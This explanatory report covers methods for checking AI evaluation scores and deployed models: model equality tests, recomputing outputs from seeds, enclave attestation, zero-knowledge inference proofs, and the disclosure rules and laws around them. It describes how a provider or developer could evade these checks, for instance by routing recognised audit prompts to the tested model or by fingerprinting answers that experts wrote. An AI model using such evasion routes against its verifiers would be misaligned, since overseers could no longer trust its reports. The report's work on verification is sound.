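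In simulations on open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the test detected changes such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits) with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than $1 each, and the test flagged 11 of them. If the false alarm rate was 5%, as in the simulations, chance would account for only one or two. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights more than a different model would have. This doesn't establish bad faith, because the host may have made a software mistake.

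Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can use the official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this comparison to test unofficial resellers. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's own on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A provider that recognised the audit's prompts could send those to the right model and everything else to a cheaper one.

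The same method could help the government office check whether the public gets the system that was tested. If the evaluator saved a few hundred ordinary answers while testing the model before release, it could later compare them with answers from the public endpoint. A clear difference would mean that the two systems are not the same. The comparison still wouldn't show which model wrote the 200 answers behind the score.

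### Recalculating some of the saved answers

To check particular answers, someone has to run the model over them again. Rounding can change the text even when everyone is honest, so repeating the request isn't enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for these changes.

When a model picks its next token at random, the software usually gives each possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and chooses the token with the highest total. A checker who knows the seed can recreate the random numbers exactly, so if the run was honest, only rounding can make the checker's choice differ from the original.

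Suppose the model scores "increases" at 5.0 and "decreases" at 4.2, and the random numbers generated from the seed add 0.1 and 1.3. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the answer should continue with "decreases". If the saved answer has "increases" instead, the gap is 0.4. A few tiny gaps probably come from rounding, but many large ones suggest a different model or different settings. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from runs known to have used the claimed model and settings.

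As with LLM-42, checking a finished text takes less computation than generating it. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method detected a model compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, while subtler changes required 1,000 to 5,000. With the largest model tested, which had 30 billion parameters, the basic method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. It could when the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider.

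Letting the evaluator choose the seed also leaves the developer little room to rerun the model until it gives a lucky answer.

*TOPLOC*, an older method, doesn't need the seed. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates the text, and the checker recalculates it. *TOPLOC* (2025) reports that the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens and that the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation.

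They also point out a weakness that matters more for evaluations. A fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but doesn't show that the model wrote it. A developer could have experts answer the 200 questions, run the model over those answers and submit genuine fingerprints.

TOPLOC has already been useful where providers have less reason to make such an effort. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers. Checking the strangers' work was up to 100 times faster than doing it. The organisers could check random batches because the strangers didn't know which ones would be chosen.

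All these checks require someone to hold the weights. For a closed model, that would have to be a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute working on the developer's premises. Bucknall and colleagues suggest such an intermediary, but think developers may be reluctant to give up control. The office would then have to trust the institute.

### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can do part of the intermediary's job. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which runs a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it loaded.

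Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for running benchmarks this way:

1. The enclave starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement covering both.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the statement. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions and grading code.
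3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and outputs a single score.
4. It publishes an attestation that binds the score to hashes of the weights, questions and code.
5. Users can later talk to the model in another enclave, which checks that its weights match the ones tested.

An enclave that releases only a score gives the government office what it needs, because neither side has to show the other its secrets. But a single score leaves no individual marks or transcripts for anyone to examine. The enclave could publish a hash of the full transcripts, so that if the evaluator revealed them later, anyone could check them against the hash.

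For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to 4 bits, because Amazon's enclaves had limited memory and no GPU. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on a GPU scored 58.9%. The prototype generated 1.84 tokens per second, so 200 answers of 500 tokens each would take about 15 hours.

The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a factor of about 48. The paper's summary gives the factor as 21.7, but its price table shows that this figure compares a GPU with an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price, but they didn't build one, and they noted in 2025 that such GPUs couldn't yet be combined to run one large model. Developers are interested in the approach. For example, Anthropic's *Confidential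 Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on using it to protect model weights and users' data.

The main objection to enclaves is that people break them. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks, including ones that read secrets from indirect signals. The machine's owner, who might be the developer, is also best placed to attempt a physical attack. Everyone also has to trust the chipmaker, because whoever controls its signing keys could forge an attestation.

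Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware would help, since readers could choose which attestation to trust. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the model weights and test questions, and breaking any one enclave would expose both. An attestation also includes the software version, so people can stop trusting a version once someone finds a flaw in it. They would then have to decide what to do about old scores from that version.

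### Proving the score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs for benchmark scores. The developer commits to the model's weights, proves the model's output on each test item, and combines the proofs to show that the committed model achieved the stated score.

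Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 5,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. To check the claimed product, one can multiply it by a column of random numbers, then multiply the second table by the same column and the first table by the result. This takes 75 million multiplications, and if the claimed product is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use similar random checks, but the checker needs only a commitment to the model's weights rather than the weights themselves.

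This used to be hopelessly slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, while newer systems prove a finished text in one go, and two systems from November 2026 are far faster still. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic and several academic partners introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The other comes from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. The table uses his figures and those in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026):

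| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 17 billion | Qwen models with about 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
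| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two rows of speeds are hard to compare because the models differ and each team used its own baseline, but proving has still become faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

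Cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss proofs for short tests on mid-sized open models. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 200 questions of that length would cost about $13 and take about five hours on one GPU.

Proving time and text length are still serious obstacles for frontier evaluations. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA-Diamond properly, which is longer than either system has handled. AISI's cyberattack simulations allow 100 million tokens per attempt. Even if FlashProve had no length limit and didn't slow down on longer texts, proving an attempt of that length would take ten and a half days on one GPU. The proof would cover what the model wrote, but not whether the simulated network responded as the transcript shows.

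These systems also prove something slightly different from an ordinary run. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so both teams replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with their integer version, and none consisted entirely of the tokens that the integer version ranked highest, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An evaluator therefore can't have the developer prove a saved result from an ordinary run. It would have to test the integer version from the start, and that version might score differently from the model customers use. For two Qwen models, Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 points on two benchmarks, which is small but as large as many gaps that people use to rank models.

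By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the reply, which would be enough for a multiple-choice test in which the model immediately answers with a letter. A second setting checks every token, but to a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including random sampling, but doesn't hide the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. He estimates that an outsider could work out a closed model's weights from about 20,000 Sable proofs, or about 100 tests of 200 questions each.

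Faster schemes check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 388 seconds to a few milliseconds by having the developer commit to all the intermediate values and reveal a few of them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to check ordinary inference directly instead of an integer version. Its default settings would let a provider skip almost half of the calculation every time without being caught, but Song argues that the usual forms of cheating, such as using a smaller model, would corrupt far more than half. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its complete proofs so far are for very small models, so others should test the method before anyone relies on it.

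These proofs don't hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. South and colleagues assume in their proposal that the test inputs are public. Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights best, but an enclave is better at keeping the questions secret.

### Tang's proposal for public replay

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when the country set up its AI Evaluation Center in 2023, proposed combining several of these methods in 2026. Tang complains that outsiders can't confirm that the system described in a developer's safety report is the one people use, or that the published transcripts are complete. Some ordinary software already meets a similar standard, because anyone can build it from its components and get a file with the same hash.

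The proposal has three parts:

1. Every released version of a model carries a hash in its name, and the developer runs it so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. The developer runs its safety tests in an enclave, which records the full transcripts and signs them.
3. A copy of the exact system goes into escrow, with a date or condition for its release fixed in advance. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that people track. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the tests.

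Until the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the sealed model produced particular outputs.

The third part is what the proposal adds to existing tools. It would eventually let an outsider re-run the original test on the original model, which is now impossible once the developer withdraws the model. A developer that expected this might also take more care with its first report. But it would have to agree to give away its weights one day, and the replay might come too late for anyone who had to decide whether to use the model. Publishing the transcripts could also reveal dangerous test questions. An enclave signs only the runs that take place in it, so a developer could still leave out earlier private runs.

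### Proofs of scores from poor tests

A valid proof can mislead people if the test is bad. If every SWE-bench Verified score had come with a hash, an attestation and a zero-knowledge proof, the benchmark's faulty problems would have distorted the scores just as much, and readers would have had more reason to believe the scores.

Secret questions make this worse, because outsiders found many of the faults described earlier by reading tasks and transcripts. Evaluators can reduce the problem by releasing a random sample of questions, letting a few independent experts read the rest, or publishing the whole test once they retire it. An attestation should also state what it covers, since hardware can support the claim that a model scored 86% on the test with a particular hash, but not the claim that the model is safe.

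### What would work on a frontier model now

| Method | Hides the weights from the checker | Hides the questions from the developer | Largest model in a published demonstration | Ready for a closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes | Not during a test through its endpoint | Any size | Yes |
| Model equality testing | Yes | No | GPT-5, whose size is not public | Yes, with a trusted reference |
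| Recalculating saved answers | No | No, if it generated the answers | 30 billion parameters (DiFR) | Only with an intermediary who has the weights |
| Enclave | Yes | Yes | 8 billion, compressed | Not yet shown |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes in FlashProve, no in Sable | No | 400 billion | No |

The Llama model in the last row is large, but there are still limits on length, and an integer version of the model is needed. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other developer currently plans to use the system in its products. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a narrower aim, proving which version of a model is running, as technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. Such a proof would let users check that they have the version an evaluator tested, even if nobody had proved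 the score itself.

The most practical plan today for the 200 secret questions is to combine the simpler methods. The evaluator seals its questions and grading code before the test, chooses the seeds if the developer allows it, and seals the outputs before anyone announces a score. A government institute with supervised access to the weights recalculates a random sample of the answers. After release, the evaluator compares the public endpoint with the ordinary answers it saved. The developer would still see the questions, so the evaluator would have to write new ones for the next model.

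## Rules on what evaluators must keep and show

An evaluator who has sealed the outputs of a test can still refuse to let anyone see them. Drug makers, many economists and companies that publish accounts don't have that choice, because laws, professional standards or journal policies set what they must keep and who may check it.

### Auditors, drug regulators and journal data editors

Auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which describes two procedures that resemble a recount and a re-run. In *recalculation*, the auditor checks the arithmetic in the company's records. In *reperformance*, the auditor independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff did first, such as matching the cash ledger against the bank statement. Auditors mostly check samples and look for errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions, so a clean opinion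 doesn't mean every figure is right.

In the US, a company that wants to sell a new drug normally gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results for each patient as well as the averages. The FDA's statisticians can recalculate the company's figures and try other analyses, such as ones that handle dropouts from the trial differently. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot project to study patient-level data itself.

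The American Economic Association's journals have had a data editor check papers before publication since 2019. The data editor's staff run the authors' code on their data and compare the output with the tables in the paper. (SCORE's analysts had more success with papers from journals that required data sharing, though that evidence was only suggestive.)

| | Company accounts | Drug trials | Economics papers |
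|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the record | The company, while the auditor keeps its own working papers | The company and the trial sites, with a copy of the data at the FDA | A public archive, or the authors if the data are confidential |
| Who recomputes | An outside auditor, whom the company pays | The regulator's statisticians | The data editor's staff |
| How long records last | Auditor's papers: ordinarily at least five years, or seven in the US | At least two years after approval in the US, and 25 years after the trial for the main trial file in the EU | No fixed end in the archive, and at least five years for data that authors keep |
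| What happens on failure | The company corrects the accounts, or the auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one | The FDA declines to approve the drug and lists the deficiencies | The authors correct the files or the paper before publication |

These checks would find different things in the running example, where the developer reported 172 right answers out of 200. An auditor who recounted the marks would get 170. A regulator's statistician would probably also ask about the five blank answers. A data editor who ran the developer's script would get 172 again and might well approve the result.

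All of these checkers can withhold something the other side wants, whether that is a clean opinion, an approval or publication, but an AI developer can publish a benchmark score without anyone's permission.

### What the AI reporting schemes ask for

Most work on AI evaluation records so far has focused on agreeing what a report should contain. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a common file format for evaluation results and a public collection of results in that format. As an example of why it's needed, they cite the LLaMA 65B model, whose score on the general-knowledge test MMLU has been reported as both 63.7 and 48.8 by evaluators using different evaluation programs.

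Papers often use "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, for two different figures calculated from the same model outputs. On one text collection, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the evaluator averages over tokens and 8.79 if the evaluator averages over words.

An Every Eval Ever record has four main parts: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the score with an explanation of the metric. An optional companion file holds the prompts, outputs, correct answers and scores for each item. Few fields are required, so the collection can include old results with missing details. Nobody can change a record after it is accepted, and corrections go through a separate procedure. Both LLaMA scores are therefore valid records, and each shows which program produced it.

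Batzner and colleagues demonstrated the companion file's use by re-running three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and comparing the scores item by item. The comparison revealed two causes of differing results that total scores alone would not have shown. On one benchmark, the original and new runs had selected different examples from the same recipe because a data-processing tool had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model's official answers were blank and had scored zero, while its new answers contained text and scored slightly above zero.

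*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable description from which a person or an AI agent could independently reimplement a benchmark without seeing the original code. The description has fields for the input data, the output, the model or code that did the task, the computing environment, the metrics with their values, and any subtasks. One file can state the problem, and other files can each supply a solution that refers back to it. In an experiment, an agent wrote such descriptions for five benchmark papers and then wrote new implementations from them. *Croissant Tasks* presents this as an early test of feasibility.

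The STREAM standard is narrower, covering the chemical and biological tests that developers describe in the safety reports they publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria include reporting the exact model version, the number of items, how the evaluator graded answers, which safeguards were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They also include stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, which few of the other schemes include. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate the result, because the model, scaffold or questions may be private.

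| Scheme | What a report should contain | Saved outputs and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Source, model and access route, settings, metric and score | In an optional file |
| Croissant Tasks | Input, output, implementation, environment, metrics, subtasks | Through a link to the output, if the author supplies one |
| STREAM | 28 criteria on purpose, grading, model version, runs, human comparison and interpretation | One example item and response |

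An outsider could recompute a score from a complete Every Eval Ever record, and possibly from a Croissant file. A report that met every STREAM criterion would not be enough. All three schemes are voluntary, so an outsider has no right to demand a file that the evaluator left out.

### What Evaluation Cards found

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much evaluators report. They listed what should accompany a score, based on a review of 52 papers with advice on evaluation and interviews with people who use evaluation results. They then built a website that combines Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results according to the abstract, or 101,955 results according to the main text.

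The website traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH", for example, turns out to concern the advanced questions in MATH-500, a smaller version of that test. For each result, the site also reports four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the report gives the settings that someone would need to run the test again.
- **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields about the benchmark have an entry.
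- **Provenance:** whether the score comes from the developer or someone else.
- **Comparability:** whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge by more than 5%.

For an ordinary test, the reproducibility signal requires only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For an agent, it also requires the evaluation program, the plan and the limits. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required entry. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits, which is worrying because the limits alone can change an agent's score by several points.

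Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers filled in an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for outside evaluators.

These figures cover only what reached the database, and evaluators may have published more. A developer may give its temperature in a footnote that nobody transcribed. Some newer models no longer accept a temperature, so a blank can be the right entry. But a reader who has to search footnotes in hundreds of reports is not much better off than one who has no settings at all. Batzner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave each of 31 reporting formats equal weight. On average, 23% of results in a format had a temperature and 27% named the service or platform that ran the model.

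The other findings are about how rarely anyone checks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores (52%) diverged by more than 5%. The 5% threshold takes no account of chance, so the 52% can't be read as a failure rate. Two runs of the 79 Intercode tasks described earlier could easily differ by more than 5% even if both were run correctly.

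The reproducibility signal is also more lenient than its name suggests. A result can pass even if the evaluator doesn't report the seed or hardware or save any outputs. Others can approximately rerun an evaluation that passes, if the model is still available, but they may not be able to recompute the original score from its outputs.

### Official guidance, and a proposal to re-run 2% of results

Government guidance on this is voluntary too. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, written mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, has a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the NAAIMES guidance cited earlier, builds on that draft and tells evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking schemes to record each change, the reason for it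 and its effect on the results. Such a log would help expose an evaluator who tried ten prompts and reported only the best, which a recount can't detect.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the government department ISED, is the fullest official guidance on what evaluators should disclose. It recommends disclosing at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. It advises withholding dangerous material, methods for bypassing safeguards, and test items that could end up in training data. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need the details to fix a weakness.

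The minimum list doesn't include marks for each item, which would improve one of ISED's examples. In that example, two models score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. ISED notes that their confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. With the marks for each question, a reader could make the paired comparison described earlier, which might show whether one is better.

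Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose a process closer to an audit, in which organisations would submit their scores, settings, seeds, confidence intervals and checks for leaked questions. An independent reviewer would check each submission, and another evaluator would re-run 2% of all submissions. The sample would include every organisation at least once per cycle, and the rest would be weighted towards results close to a safety limit, such as a system that takes unsafe actions almost 20% of the time. If the new result fell outside the reported confidence interval, the parties would try to resolve the difference, and a governing body would decide disputes from the recorded evidence.

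If an organisation inflated ten results, a purely random 2% sample for re-runs would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. Re-running one result from every organisation would use up the whole 2% if each submitted 50 results, and would need more than 2% if they submitted fewer. The threat of a check can still deter people, as it does with taxes, but only if being caught has consequences for them, and the proposal sets no penalty.

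The test for agreement is also easy to pass on short benchmarks. The developer in the running example reported 86% on 200 questions, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 91%. The re-run's score of 84% is within that interval, so the result would pass and nobody would discover the counting error. Recounting every submission would take less work than re-running 2% of them and would catch that error, provided the evaluators handed in their marks. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in practice.

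### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate models with "systemic risk", which Raza and colleagues summarize as models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations or designated by the European Commission. For these models, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation methods and results.

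Article 92 of the Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the documentation isn't enough to judge whether the developer has complied. The Office can demand access to the model through an endpoint or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Most of the large Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. NAAIMES notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. Several of its other provisions affect whether anyone can check a score:

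- Signatories keep descriptions of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after releasing the model.
- Their report to the AI Office includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.
- They have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search.

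Five samples show what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on whether it was graded correctly. If the grader wrongly accepted 4 answers out of 200, five random samples would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of those errors. The right to ask for more samples is much more useful, but a developer could keep the required descriptions for ten years and still delete most of the outputs.

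California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but they must keep the unredacted report for five years. This requirement covers only the report, which might not contain any scores.

Auditing laws are newer. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits starting in 2028, and California turned to auditing in its 2026 legislation. An annual audit could catch a miscounted score if the auditor gets the marks and is told to recount them. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own safety policy could confirm that the developer ran every promised test and still miss an incorrect total.

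| Rule | Could someone recompute a score from what the developer must keep? | Who is entitled to try? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not from a description of methods and results alone | The AI Office and experts it appoints |
| EU code of practice | Only if the developer kept all the outputs and marks | The AI Office, while outside evaluators run their own tests |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody in particular, though the state can sue over violations |
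| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Only if the audit covers the marks | The auditor |

None of these rules gives academics, journalists, customers or rival companies a right to check evaluation results. Drug regulation is similar in that the FDA doesn't publish patients' records. But the FDA receives the data with every application, whereas the AI Office gets it only if it asks.

### Access by agreement

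Some evaluators get access through agreements with AI companies instead. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Government evaluators can test these companies' models before release, often with fewer safeguards, and again afterwards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The agreements give the government much deeper access than any of the disclosure rules do, but some of the testing is classified, so the public may never be able to see or recompute those results.

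In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator inside the company could see the crashed and abandoned runs that a published log leaves out, which is the evidence outsiders most lack. For this to help anyone else, the evaluator would need access to the complete list of runs, permission to keep copies, and freedom to publish without the company's approval. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows why the last condition matters.

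A broader agreement followed on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is no more binding than the previous step, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could withdraw from any of these promises just when an evaluator found something embarrassing, which a company under a statutory audit can't lawfully do.

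### The case against strict rules

Small evaluators may not be able to afford to follow strict rules. NAAIMES notes that outside evaluators are often short of money, and calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Ghosh and colleagues say that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have rarely been widely adopted. If a rule deters small evaluators, more scores will come only from developers.

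How much work a rule creates depends on what it requires. Filling in 28 fields by hand takes time, but evaluation programs such as Inspect already write a log, and Every Eval Ever has software that converts logs from Inspect and two other popular programs. Saving the log adds little to the cost of a test, while losing it can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A rule could therefore require everyone to keep the log and only large developers to pay for an audit. ISED also recommends scaling disclosure to the risk of the system.

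Leaked questions are a harder problem. ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators need to withhold a large share of questions rather than just a few. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with NIST's centre, made the same argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that people can trust the results because the models have never seen the data.

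Evaluators can be required to keep records without having to publish them. An evaluator can release the score for each numbered question and show the questions only to an auditor. A public body can also hold the questions. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST service that tests models on hidden data sets from outside experts, with the same metrics for every model. Readers have to trust NIST's scoring, but NIST has no model of its own to promote.

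A transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent could help someone make one, so no retention rule should require publishing it. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in their report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already share many details with such institutes. A statement is useful only if it specifies what the institute did, since "we read the methods" is much weaker than "we recounted all 200 marks". Someone could also steal stored transcripts, so a rule might allow a developer to deposit them with the institute and delete its own copy. The cryptographic methods described earlier can reduce how much anyone has to reveal, but not yet for long tests of the largest models.

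The best-supported objection to rules is that they lead to box-ticking. ISED warns that rigid rules can encourage gaming. Angermeir and colleagues examined materials with "reusable" badges and found that about half fell short a year later. Conference checklists had no clear effect on most of what authors reported. Evaluation Cards gives no grades or pass marks because Ghosh and colleagues want to show readers what is missing, not enforce a standard.

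A complete form can still contain a wrong number. Every Eval Ever's software checks only that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, so it would accept the developer's 172. Economics journals check for such errors by running the submitted code themselves. A rule for AI scores could similarly require the evaluator to hand over the marks so that someone else can write a few lines of code to count them, which takes a few minutes for a test of 200 questions.
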